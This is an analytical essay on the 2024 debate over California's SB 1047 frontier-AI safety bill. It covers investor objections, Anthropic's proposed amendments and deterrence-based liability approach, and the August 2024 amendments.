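Trade groups for the largest technology companies had opposed SB 1047 since February. Start-ups spoke out only in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024), as did partners at a16z and engineers sympathetic to "effective accelerationism", a movement that sees no need to fear or regulate AI. Chris Lengerich, founder of the start-up Context Fund, first took his concerns to Wiener's office, then went public because he found the resulting changes inadequate.

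In an interview a16z published in June, Anjney Midha, a general partner at the firm, said founders and investors felt "blindsided". Y Combinator had less reason to be surprised, since Wiener had published his outline in September 2023 and had asked the incubator for comments that year. Pluribus News also quoted Midha's warning that the bill would "set a precedent for other states". That concern helps to explain why investors fought a bill that exempted nearly all their companies.

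Y Combinator took its first public position on 21 June, with a letter to the chairs of the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024) counted more than 140 founders among the signatories, while The Markup later put the number at more than 130. Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, said the letter had come from its founders in under 48 hours and spoke for "Little Tech". About half of the companies Y Combinator supported worked on AI. The signatures show strong feeling within one investor's network, but they are weaker evidence about start-ups in general, some of which had registered support for the bill.

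ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* summarised the founders' main objections: developers should not be held responsible for other people's misuse, the computing threshold would soon be out of date, the shutdown duty might amount to a ban on open-source AI, and vague terms would let judges interpret the law as they liked. A few days later, a16z published its own open letter, predicting a "chilling effect" on AI investment (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*).

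Wiener answered both firms on 1 July. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he complained that neither had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill. a16z (2024) replied on 2 August with a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. Ramaswamy asked Wiener to reconsider the perjury clause and offered to discuss the rest, but proposed no replacement wording. Dan Hendrycks, who led the Center for AI Safety, had already said that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content".

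After the veto, Martin Casado, the a16z partner who had campaigned hardest, said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*).

### Whether developers could have gone to jail

The most alarming claim came from a Y Combinator letter, which warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (Silicon Republic, *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*, 2024). The founders based this on a clause that required certain statements "under penalty of perjury". Perjury means lying under oath or in a document that carries the same penalty.

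The main statement at issue was the yearly certification of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The June text, printed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, required the officer to assess the model's possible harms and the risk that the safety and security protocol (SSP) would fail. In the certification, the officer also had to explain how they had checked the company's compliance, including which documents and tests they relied on.

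The people at risk of prosecution were therefore mainly a few senior people at companies with covered models. A programmer who built a product on someone else's model did not have to certify anything.

To be convicted of perjury, those officers would also have had to lie. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that California prosecutors must show that the person wilfully stated something they knew was false. An officer could have committed perjury by reporting that tests had found the model gave no help with biological weapons, after reading results that showed the opposite. An officer who had never thought of a particular misuse could not have known that a statement about it was false. If that misuse led to a disaster, the state might have sued the company for taking too little care, but failing to foresee it would not have been a crime.

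In its August letter, a16z made a narrower argument. It conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about deliberate conduct, but objected that officers would be swearing to judgements about risk and might face charges for leaving out some terrible outcome, however unlikely. Leaving out a risk that one honestly considers negligible is not a knowing lie. Officers would still have had some reason for caution, because California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood. Swearing that specified tests had found no ability to help build a weapon would have been much safer than swearing that a model could never help anyone build one.

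The firm's lawyers expected companies to protect themselves by listing every conceivable danger, which would make the certifications less informative. They cited research on financial reporting in which analysts made worse decisions as companies disclosed more beyond a certain point. This criticism of the clause is reasonable even if no prosecutor brings a case.

Critics had a better argument against the spring version of the bill, which also applied the penalty of perjury to the forecast a developer made when claiming the limited duty exemption. Lengerich said perjury made sense for statements about the past, and asked how a judge and jury would view his forecast ten years later. But the exemption was optional, and the bill protected developers who made a good-faith error if they reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped using the model until they complied. The committee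 removed the exemption the same week Y Combinator released its letter.

The jail claim was therefore false under both versions. In June a16z had described the risk more accurately, as jail for "misrepresenting a model's capabilities", but it did not add that the misrepresentation had to be deliberate. Brookings noted that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges because intent is hard to prove, but also that some people feared an ambitious prosecutor might misuse the clause. Tech Policy Press reported that legislators replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one in August.

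### Whether start-ups would have been covered

Wiener responded to most of the founders' fears by saying that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. The firm called this threshold "largely meaningless", because many AI start-ups, including several in its own portfolio, had raised more than that to pay for training. But the bill counted the computing cost of a single model, so a company could raise $300 million, spend it on staff, data and several smaller models, and never train a model the bill covered.

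To show that the bill's reach would grow, a16z counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. But a16z misread the bill, which applied that threshold to the fine-tuning of a model that was already covered. These three models were trained from scratch, so the bill would have covered them only if their training had used more than 10^26 operations. None of the three developers was a small company either.

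The firm also cited an estimate that the computing power used in training was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a successor to the largest Llama 3.1 model would pass 10^26 operations in about eight months. This was a good reason to expect models covered by the bill soon, but the companies with the largest budgets would have built them first.

The firm next argued from Moore's law, but falling computing costs would take a given training run out of the bill's scope. If the same money buys twice as much computing every two years, a run that costs $100 million in 2024 costs about $50 million in 2026, below the bill's floor. The firm compared the bill to 1990s export controls whose definition of a supercomputer would now include a smartphone. Those controls were based only on computing speed, whereas the bill covered a newly trained model only if it also met a cost threshold.

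a16z had a stronger case on fine-tuning. The June text set no minimum cost for it, so Wiener was wrong to say that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million. Under the same assumption about Moore's law, the cost of fine-tuning at the threshold, about $30 million in 2024, would have halved in two years, and a well-funded start-up might eventually have exceeded the threshold. Only the final text added the $10 million minimum.

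Brookings replied that a16z had misread the definition of "developer". That criticism applies to a16z's broader claim that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The June text placed the developer's duties on whoever trained the original model or fine-tuned it beyond the threshold, so a start-up that made smaller changes would have had no such duties.

Y Combinator and a16z also distrusted the Frontier Model Division, a state office that earlier versions of the bill would have created to oversee developers. The Division could have changed the bill's computing thresholds from 2027. According to a16z, it could have done so with "no requirements or guardrails", but the June text required it to follow scientific evidence and accepted standards, and to target the models with the greatest risk of critical harm. It could have changed the fine-tuning threshold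 but not the $100 million floor.

These corrections do not refute the indirect form of the start-up argument, Meta's warning about companies that build on open-weight models. The August letter also raised the possibility that a court might order a developer to shut down a model, which would cut off every business that used it. Companies that rented access to a closed model would have been the most exposed. But the June text allowed a shutdown order only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and the interruption might well be justified then.

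### New liability, vague terms and the shutdown duty

Both sides overstated their case on liability. Wiener told the firms that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The June text also allowed the state to act against an imminent threat, before a catastrophe occurred. But a16z was right that the bill created new civil liability, since its fines, audits and reporting duties went beyond ordinary negligence law.

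The firm was less convincing when it argued that developers had little liability under existing law. It relied on a California rule that often prevents customers from suing for negligence over purely financial losses that their contract should govern. The rule would give a model's developer little protection against claims over deaths from a weapon or injuries from an attack on a power grid, because these are physical harms and the victims usually have no contract with the developer.

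The dispute over vagueness concerned the terms "frontier model" and "artificial intelligence". Y Combinator feared that a court could treat Google's search algorithm as a "frontier model". Wiener replied that the bill did not use that term, which was not quite right, because the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division. But the bill's duties depended on its definition of a covered model, whose thresholds excluded ordinary software. Those thresholds are also an answer to a16z's complaint that the definition of artificial intelligence contained undefined words such as "outputs" and "influence".

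a16z also criticised the thin definition of "reasonable assurance", as Mozilla did a few days later. The problem was real, since a developer could not tell how much less than certainty would be enough. Wiener had invited the investors to suggest clearer language, but the August letter contained none.

Wiener had missed a drafting error in the shutdown duty that a16z found. He assured the firms that the duty covered only models within the developer's control, but the June definition attached that condition to derivatives and not to "a covered model" itself. Wiener's reading was still the better one, because the bill classed even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the duty did not cover a downloaded copy. Brookings considered the wording ambiguous, and the final amendments added the missing condition.

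The firm's practical objections to the shutdown requirement were weaker. It argued that every developer would need a "kill switch" because nobody could know before training whether a model would be covered, but a company about to spend $100 million on computing power would normally know. The firm also feared that hackers would exploit the switch, but the bill did not require the switch to be part of the model.

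### Closed models and the effect on California

In its August letter, the firm accused the bill of favouring closed models. Wiener had pointed to a new advisory committee for open-source AI and a seat for that community on the supervising board. The firm answered that these were no real benefit, because the committee could only suggest tax credits, which the legislature would have to pass separately, and courts might treat the committee's guidelines as a test of what was reasonable. The firm was right about the tax credits, but its claim about the courts was overstated, because the June text directed the evaluation guidelines at models that lacked the ability to cause critical harm.

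Investors also predicted that companies would leave California. a16z cited job losses in San Francisco and San Jose between 2022 and 2023, and decisions by Apple, HP and Tesla to move headquarters or build elsewhere. These examples concern the technology industry as a whole and predate the bill. California was doing much better in AI. Bloomberg Law reported that Bay Area companies received over $27 billion in venture funding for AI start-ups in 2023, more than half of the world total.

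Ramaswamy added a legal reason for developers to leave California. Wiener had said that the bill covered any developer doing business in the state, but the operative text contained no such condition, and courts presume that state laws do not apply outside the state. The firm therefore argued that developers could avoid the bill by moving. It also argued that the bill burdened interstate commerce so heavily that it was unconstitutional. The first argument weakens the second, because a law that out-of-state developers can avoid burdens other states less. The firm cited *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which several justices supported weighing such burdens against local benefits. But in that case the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from farms that broke its animal-welfare rules, including farms in other states.

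Finally, a16z called the bill unnecessary because federal law already made it a crime to build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Those laws punish the attacker, whereas SB 1047 concerned the precautions taken by the company whose model the attacker might use.

### Investors' stakes in frontier developers

In its August letter, a16z said it had invested in nearly 100 AI companies but did not name them. They included frontier developers on both sides of the dispute. The firm had bought shares in OpenAI in 2023, according to press reports, and xAI named it as an investor in a $6 billion funding round in May 2024. It had also led a 2023 round for Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. Y Combinator had a small stake in OpenAI through one of its funds, which invested while Sam Altman, later OpenAI's full-time chief executive, was running the incubator.

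Large technology companies had much more money in the frontier developers than either firm did. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google had promised Anthropic about $2 billion.

| Investor | Developer | Investor's position on SB 1047 | Developer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| a16z | OpenAI | Opposed | Opposed |
| a16z | xAI | Opposed | Endorsed by its owner, Elon Musk |
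| Y Combinator | OpenAI | Opposed | Opposed |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | Neutral | Opposed |
| Google | Anthropic | Opposed | Asked for changes |

The published letters and press reports contain no example of an investor telling a frontier developer which side to take. The positions of xAI and Anthropic are hard to explain if investors dictated them. OpenAI's opposition is easier to explain that way, but OpenAI also had its own reasons to oppose the bill, and none of the three investors in the table held a voting seat on its board.

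*Lies and deception*, by Garrison Lovely and a co-author, traces the claim that the bill's shutdown duty would destroy open-source AI. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, repeated it in *Fortune* without mentioning that a16z had invested in her new company. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, cited Li when she opposed the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi. The article is openly hostile to a16z, and this sequence does not prove that the investment shaped Li's opinion. Researchers at Caltech also opposed the bill.

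Opponents saw conflicts of interest among the supporters too. Hendrycks, whose organisation's advocacy arm sponsored the bill, was an adviser to xAI. Some of the supporting groups had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that had funded much work on AI risk. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, dismissed a list of these groups as "EA just doing EA things".

### Lobbying expenditure

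Fortune (2024) reported that by the time the bill reached Governor Newsom, OpenAI, Y Combinator and a16z had registered lobbyists working on it. Lovely and his co-author wrote that a16z had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers. How much any of them spent on SB 1047 is unknown.

It is hard to tell from Google's filings how much the company spent against SB 1047. Google reported spending $10.7 million on lobbying in California between July and September 2024, its highest quarterly total in the state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). But the same disclosure covered lobbying on more than 30 bills and lobbying of the governor's office and several agencies, and LAist found no breakdown of the spending. One of the other bills would have made technology platforms pay news publishers, which threatened Google's business more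 directly than SB 1047 did. The $10.7 million is therefore an upper limit on what Google reported spending against SB 1047 that quarter, and the actual amount was probably far lower.

Google also gave $107,500 in campaign contributions to 39 sitting legislators and the lieutenant governor on 13 September, two weeks after the legislature passed the bill. These contributions were separate from its lobbying spending.

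An investment firm's lobbying registration, or even its total lobbying spending, may have more to do with raising money than with changing a law. Since 2011, California has required people who seek investments from its public pension funds to register as lobbyists. Fortune (2023) found a16z's head of investor relations on the register for this reason, months before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

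## Anthropic's "support if amended" letter of July 2024

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, drew up a list of changes to SB 1047, whereas the investors campaigned against the bill without offering Wiener any replacement wording. On 23 July 2024 Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's state and local policy lead, sent the list to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and copied in Wiener. Wicks's committee was the last to consider the bill before the full Assembly voted, so this was the last good chance to rewrite it.

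Dempsey headed the seven-page letter "support if amended", a formal position in California lobbying. An organisation that takes this position does not support the present text but promises to do so if legislators make stated changes. Anthropic (2024) committed itself to support the bill if legislators made all of the amendments it requested, but said it "may or may not" support the result if they made only some. The company did not ask anyone to defeat the bill.

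Anthropic's promise of support was valuable because no other major AI company had offered one, but to secure it Wiener would have had to give up most of the state's power to act before a catastrophe. The offer also left Anthropic free to decide its position later if only some of its amendments were accepted, which was the most likely outcome. This happened within a month, and Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill".

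### Why Anthropic wanted a different law

Anthropic agreed with the bill's supporters about the danger. It wrote that existing AI systems were mostly incapable of causing a catastrophe, but that future systems probably could soon, either through misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons or by acting destructively on their own. It also wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks, so regulation had to supply them. Jack Clark, a co-founder who led the company's policy work, was blunter in 2023, when he called corporate incentives "horrendously warped, including ours" in a remark to Vox quoted by Lovely.

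Anthropic already had a plan much like the SSP that the bill would have required. Under this plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company tests each new generation of models for dangerous abilities and adopts stronger protections when a model crosses a risk threshold. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic had similar policies. Anthropic had applied its own to two major product launches and considered it an effective safeguard and a reasonable burden for any company able to spend $100 million on training a model. It therefore wanted the law to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", which would require every frontier developer to have a plan and describe it honestly to the public, and would give developers a reason to make their plans effective.

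Anthropic's main objection was to enforcement. Under the June text, the state could sue a developer whose SSP fell short of the bill's standards even if nobody had been harmed. Anthropic thought this might suit a mature industry with known best practices, but that AI safety had none. As evidence, it cited its experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was the first of its kind and less than a year old. The company's leaders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting the policy, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities.

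Anthropic expected the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office, to do worse. The Division would have reviewed developers' certifications, accredited auditors and issued guidance on limiting harm, according to The Markup. It would have had no experience building frontier models. Anthropic warned that its guidance might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe, and that a Division with a political agenda could hurt start-ups and independent developers as well as large companies.

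Anthropic's account of its Responsible Scaling Policy is useful evidence because the company had tried to write such a plan and wanted it to work. But Anthropic exaggerated when it called the bill "prescriptive". *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a detailed critique on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the bill set requirements for the structure of the plan, not for how companies should evaluate their models. The real constraint was that the Attorney General could ask a court to overrule a company's view that its tests were good enough.

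Anthropic's alternative, the deterrence approach, had three parts:

1. A company that spends more than $100 million on training a model must write and publish an SSP. The state neither dictates nor enforces what the plan contains.
2. Before any harm occurs, the state's main task is to enforce honesty. It can act against a company that publishes no plan or misrepresents how well it follows the plan.
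3. If a catastrophe occurs, and the plan fell short of best practices or relevant standards in a way that materially contributed to it, the developer shares liability. This applies even if someone else's actions helped to cause the catastrophe.

Anthropic thought best practices would emerge as companies tried different plans and learned from them. It still preferred disclosure to detailed technical rules when it endorsed a later bill, SB 53 (Anthropic, 2025).

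### The comparison with a laptop maker

Anthropic concluded that AI developers have a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses of their models by others and to take reasonable measures against them. Opponents of SB 1047 often compared developers to the makers of engines, trucks or word processors, who are not blamed for their customers' crimes. Anthropic rejected a similar comparison with laptop makers. It reasoned that courts rightly do not hold a manufacturer liable when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent such misuse, whereas a developer can train an AI model to avoid destructive behaviour and to resist people who try to use it for destruction.

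The argument is strong for a model that a company runs on its own computers, since the company can also monitor customers and cut them off. It is harder to apply to open-weight models, where the developer's surest protection is to withhold the model. The ability to prevent a harm cannot create a duty on its own, since a laptop maker could prevent misuse by selling no laptops. The burden of prevention also matters, and courts already consider it in negligence cases.

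*SB 1047 is Amended*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional by a long-standing critic of the bill, drew the opposite lesson from computers. It asked readers to imagine a law from 1984, the year of the first Macintosh, that made manufacturers liable for any major harm someone did with a computer. Such a law would probably have damaged the industry, but Anthropic proposed a narrower rule that tied liability to a defect in the developer's own precautions. The essay conceded that AI might turn out to be unlike the computer, but called for evidence of that before the legislature acted. Anthropic thought the trend in AI capabilities was evidence enough.

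### What Anthropic asked for

The table compares the June text with Anthropic's requests. The company presented the first six as its main changes and the rest as minor.

| Subject | The June text | Anthropic's request |
|---|---|---|
| State action before harm | Lawsuits over any breach of the bill | Only for failing to write, publish or carry out an SSP, for materially false statements about it, or for an imminent catastrophic risk |
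| Liability after a catastrophe | No clause on the quality of the SSP | The SSP's quality becomes a factor in deciding whether the developer took reasonable care |
| Frontier Model Division | A new state office | No Division; the existing agency GovOps may raise the thresholds for covered models |
| Prices | Rules on pricing and access for sellers of computing power and AI models | Delete |
| Cloud customers | Providers must check the identity of large customers | Delete |
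| Whistleblowers | Protection for reports of rule-breaking or of an unreasonable risk from any model | Protection for reports of false statements about the SSP or failure to follow it |
| Test procedures | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat | Less precision |
| Outside testers | A clause that might have barred them until the developer had tested the model | Remove the obstacle |
| Perjury | Criminal penalty for false certifications | Remove |
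| Critical harm | Includes other grave harms of comparable severity | Remove this category; exclude military and intelligence operations that serve US national security objectives |
| Filing of the SSP | With the Division | Publish a redacted version and keep a copy for five years |
| Contractors | Whistleblower rules extend to contractors and subcontractors | Direct employees of the developer only |
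| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | 3 × 10^25 operations | $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater |
| Deletion of a model | A court could order it | "Full securing": delete all but a minimal number of highly protected copies |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |

Anthropic promised to support the bill only if legislators made all of its amendments, but it introduced the minor ones with "such as", so legislators could not be certain that they had the whole list.

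Anthropic's request on whistleblowers is the hardest to reconcile with its own reasoning. The company feared that broad protection would encourage employees to leak trade secrets over matters with little connection to catastrophic risk. Legislators had expanded the clause in June because current and former staff of OpenAI and Google had complained that existing protections covered illegal activity, while many dangers of AI were not yet illegal. Under the deterrence approach, each company would choose the contents of its plan, so an employee might believe the plan was dangerously weak. Anthropic's version of the clause would not have covered that employee's report if the company was following the plan and describing it truthfully. Anthropic said it did not intend to limit the protections in California's Labor Code, but those protections had the same gap.

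The LessWrong critique found it odd for a company to want the power to stop employees who had reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe from speaking to the Attorney General. It suggested instead reducing the damage a mistaken report could do. It was more sympathetic to Anthropic's concern about contractors. Anthropic had warned that the rules would cover everyone from data labelers to food vendors, perhaps hundreds of thousands of workers.

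Few people concerned about catastrophic risk would have objected to removing the pricing rules. The LessWrong critique also supported removing them, because they seemed to force anyone with a large enough computing cluster to sell access to it. The case for removing the cloud rules was weaker. Anthropic said they duplicated federal requirements, but the critique argued that this was a good reason to drop them only if the next president could not repeal the federal ones. President Biden's executive order was revoked six months later, which supported this concern.

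The new fine-tuning threshold would have helped some companies and hurt others. The June text set the threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations, which cost about $30 million at the time. Anthropic's threshold would have been lower than that for original models that cost less than about $300 million, and higher for more expensive ones. For a $100 million model it was $10 million, so a company that fine-tuned the model would have become responsible for the result sooner. For a $1 billion model it was $100 million, so a company that spent $50 million on fine-tuning would have become the developer of a new covered model under the June text but not under Anthropic's version.

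Anthropic asked for less precise test plans partly because a training run can last several months, and a developer cannot describe every later test before it begins. The LessWrong critique expressed doubt that a company could carry out a test reliably if it could not write down the procedure. Both points have some merit, and a law could address them by requiring detailed test plans after training but before release.

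The longer deadline for incident reports is easier to defend for some incidents than for others. Anthropic said that a 72-hour limit would distract the people responding to the incident. That is plausible for an ambiguous software failure that takes days to understand. But if someone had stolen a model's parameters, the authorities would have had good reason to want immediate notice, even without a full explanation. The rationale for full securing was clearer, since a deleted model cannot be recovered if the court's order turns out to be a mistake.

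Anthropic wanted GovOps to be able to raise the thresholds, and so narrow the law, as people learned more about the risks. In its letter, the company did not propose letting GovOps lower them if smaller models proved dangerous.

### How the deterrence approach would work after a catastrophe

Suppose a developer spends $200 million training a model and publishes an SSP. The plan includes tests of whether the model can help attack a power grid, but not of what customers could make it do by fine-tuning it. Rival companies run such tests. A criminal group fine-tunes the model through the developer's paid service and uses it to black out a large region for a week. The blackout kills hundreds of people and causes $2 billion in damage.

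Anthropic did not say who would sue. It described the bill as mostly a way to strengthen and clarify tort law, under which injured people claim damages, so the obvious plaintiffs are families of people killed and owners of damaged property. Businesses that lost only income would have a weaker claim. The Attorney General could probably sue as well, since Anthropic wanted to restrict only those state lawsuits brought before harm occurred.

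The families could try to sue even without SB 1047, as Wiener had told developers and as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson presumed in *In Support of SB 1047*. Anthropic's proposal would still have helped them by giving them a published plan to compare with other companies' plans and by making it harder for the developer to argue that the criminals alone were responsible.

To win, the families would have to establish several things:

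- The blackout was a catastrophe of the kind the bill defined. With so many deaths and $2 billion in damage, this would be easy.
- The developer's plan fell short of best practices or relevant standards. The rivals' tests would be good evidence.
- The defect materially contributed to the blackout. The families would need to show that the missing test would probably have exposed the danger, and that the developer could then have done something to prevent the attack or make it harder.
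- The developer failed to take reasonable care. The quality of the plan would count towards this, but the court could consider other evidence.

It is not entirely clear how much weight the plan would have carried. In its summary, Anthropic wrote that a developer with such a defective plan "should also share liability", but its list of amendments asked only for the plan's quality to be "a factor". *SB 1047 is Amended* read the proposal as making the plan decisive, or nearly so, for liability, but acknowledged that others disagreed. On that reading, a company whose plan matched its rivals' would be fairly safe. The list of amendments is the better guide because it contains what Anthropic asked legislators to put into the bill. Its wording would have given companies less certainty.

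If no company had tested the effects of fine-tuning, the developer would argue that it had followed the best practice of the day. In negligence law, an industry's common practice is evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it, so the families could reply that the whole industry had been careless. A judge or jury would have to decide with the help of expert witnesses, many of whom might work for the developer or its competitors. According to the LessWrong critique, courts were less likely than a state agency to fall under the industry's influence, but almost certain to lack technical expertise. Anthropic had objected to the Frontier Model Division partly because it would have been inexperienced. Its own proposal would have left the hardest technical judgements to judges and juries with even less experience, although they would have had a real accident to examine.

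Even a successful lawsuit might not compensate the victims in full. A commenter on the LessWrong critique gave the example of a developer with $5 billion. The developer could pay for $1 billion in damage, so the threat of liability would encourage the right amount of care. But if its model contributed to a $400 billion catastrophe, the victims could recover at most 1.25 percent of their losses.

The incentive to take precautions shrinks in the same proportion, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. A safety measure that reduces the probability of a catastrophe by *r* is worth *r* × *D* to society, where *D* is the damage the catastrophe would cause. If *D* is greater than the developer's wealth, *W*, the measure saves the developer only *r* × *W* in expected damages. In the commenter's example, a measure that lowers the probability by one in a thousand would be worth $400 million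 to society and $5 million to the company. If the measure costs $50 million, liability alone gives the company no financial reason to adopt it.

The problem is less severe for a company as rich as Google than for a start-up with one expensive model. Developers also have reasons beyond damages to avoid a disaster, including their reputations and their employees' consciences. But Anthropic argued for regulation because it considered existing incentives inadequate, and its proposal would have improved them least for the largest catastrophes. Another commenter suggested compulsory insurance, which Anthropic did not propose. Insurance would make more money available and could reward safer companies with lower premiums, but it would work only if insurers could judge safety practices accurately and remain solvent after a catastrophe.

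### Whether liability comes too late

Some supporters of the bill thought the state should prevent a catastrophe instead of waiting to punish the company afterwards. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, told Vox that Anthropic's proposal was "like banning the FDA from requiring clinical trials". The LessWrong critique made the same objection in more detail. If a company submitted a grossly inadequate testing plan, the June text would have let the Attorney General sue before anyone was hurt. Anthropic's amendments would have removed this power, the bill's main tool for preventing harm. The critique conceded that nobody knew how often the state would have used the power well.

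Anthropic replied that liability works before any harm occurs, because a company that expects to pay for a catastrophe has a reason to prevent one. The company also knows far more about its own models than a regulator does, and it can change its precautions as soon as it learns something new, while a regulation might commit the whole industry to a poor method for years. Anthropic's proposal would still have let the Attorney General sue before a catastrophe over a missing plan, a false statement about the plan, a failure to carry it out or an imminent catastrophic risk. Tegmark's comparison is therefore too sweeping, although the state would have had no power to judge whether the tests in a plan were good enough.

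Under this approach, a company could have published a short plan with hardly any tests, followed it and described it truthfully. The state could then have acted only once a catastrophe was imminent, and without good tests it might not have recognized the danger. Anthropic presented this freedom as an advantage, and thought the approach would appeal to "honest skeptics", who could ignore risks they did not believe in "at their own peril". Lovely reports in *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* (2024) that Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, found this line "jaw-dropping".

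Cohen had good reason to object, because most of the peril would fall on other people. The passage also exposes a flaw in the deterrence approach, which is that the threat of liability affects a company only as far as it believes a catastrophe might happen. A developer that sincerely puts the probability at zero expects to pay nothing and has no reason to take precautions. Deterrence would therefore put the least pressure on the developers who most underestimated the danger. A rule requiring adequate tests from every developer would not depend on what each one believed.

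The choice between the two approaches depends partly on the order in which disasters occur. If several accidents costing around $1 billion come well before anything much larger, companies will learn from lawsuits what courts expect, and best practices can develop as Anthropic hoped. They will learn this too late if the first serious accident is enormous. Anthropic thought models with catastrophic capabilities were likely in the near future, which left little time for this kind of learning. Another LessWrong commenter argued similarly that if very powerful AI was two or three years away, the state needed to start building a competent Frontier Model Division immediately.

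The case for deterrence is strongest if the Division would have done its job badly. Bad guidance could have wasted safety staff's time on useless paperwork, and a developer that had satisfied the state might have looked less hard for other dangers. But nothing in the bill stopped a company from taking more precautions than the state recommended. The legislature could also have kept the power to act against grossly inadequate plans while leaving companies free to choose among reasonable ones. That would have addressed much of Anthropic's concern about unsettled science without letting a company decide that it needed no serious tests.

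### How supporters and critics received the letter

Axios' *Anthropic weighs in on California AI bill* (2024) first reported the letter on 25 July, and the San Francisco Chronicle later published the full text. Some LessWrong readers at first wondered whether the letter was genuine. One of them singled out the sentence in which Anthropic proposed to focus on companies that had caused "actual catastrophes".

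Wiener told Lovely that he appreciated the letter's detailed feedback and that his team felt positive about the "bulk" of the proposals, but he was reluctant to abandon enforcement before harm occurs. He was more flexible about the Frontier Model Division, telling an audience at Y Combinator in July that he was open to dropping it.

People who worked on AI safety were less pleased. A researcher at a leading AI company told Lovely that colleagues in safety seemed broadly to support the bill and were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". Vox reported that safety groups were disappointed because they had expected Anthropic to welcome more oversight. Tegmark accused the company of a "cynical procedural move", claiming that its amendments touched on every committee's work and so gave each another chance to kill the bill. But only the Appropriations Committee considered the bill between the letter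 and the floor votes.

The LessWrong critique was less conclusive. Its writer was unsure whether the June bill would do more good than harm, and expected Anthropic's version to have much less effect either way. The writer would have accepted the gamble on the Frontier Model Division, and thought the letter's priorities were odd for a company worried about human extinction. Early lawsuits, repeatable tests and broad whistleblower protection all have drawbacks, but they make more sense when the aim is to prevent an irreversible disaster.

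*SB 1047 is Amended*, written by an opponent of the bill, gave the letter some of its warmest praise, calling it thoughtful and sensible. The writer had hoped the letter would lead to a workable compromise. This lends some support to Anthropic's prediction that a narrower bill would attract more supporters, but the writer still opposed the version that emerged in August.

In its letter, Anthropic asked legislators to make liability the centre of the law. It wanted to choose its own precautions and accepted that a court might later find them inadequate. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told The Markup that technology companies feared the bill because "liability is alien to tech", which does not fit Anthropic's request well.

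## The amendments of August 2024 and Anthropic's assessment of them

The Assembly Appropriations Committee, to which Anthropic had sent its list, passed SB 1047 with amendments on 15 August 2024. KQED reported that the committee split along party lines. The amended text appeared on 19 August, and the Assembly changed it again on 22 August, according to the bill's history on FastDemocracy. The text sent to the governor in September matched the 22 August version in substance.

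Accounts differed on whom Wiener was trying to satisfy. WebJosh's *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August* described the changes as concessions to critics such as OpenAI, Meta and Google, and said they also reflected some of Anthropic's suggestions. Crouse (2024), *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, credited them to Anthropic in its headline. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

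The bill's wording suggests that both Anthropic and investors influenced the amendments. Some of the changes match requests in Anthropic's letter that had little to do with the public dispute. But investors had campaigned just as hard for the two changes that drew the most attention, the removal of the perjury clause and of the Frontier Model Division.

### Who got what

The table compares the bill's 3 July text, published by the legislation-tracking site LegiScan, with the final text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), part of an archive of AI laws and policies. The July text was current when Anthropic wrote its letter.

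| Subject | Who wanted a change | Text of 3 July | Text of 22 August | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division | Anthropic, a16z, Y Combinator, trade associations | New office under a five-member board | No Division; GovOps and a nine-member board take over some tasks | Partly met |
| State action before harm | Anthropic | Fines for any violation; court orders only after harm or for an imminent threat | Fines only after harm or for an imminent threat; court orders without that limit | Partly met |
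| Quality of the SSP | Anthropic | Appears only in optional instructions for juries | A factor in deciding whether the developer took reasonable care | Met |
| Perjury | Anthropic, a16z, Y Combinator | Certifications under penalty of perjury | Signed statements without that penalty | Met |
| "Reasonable assurance" | a16z, Mozilla | The standard for the SSP | "Reasonable care" | Met |
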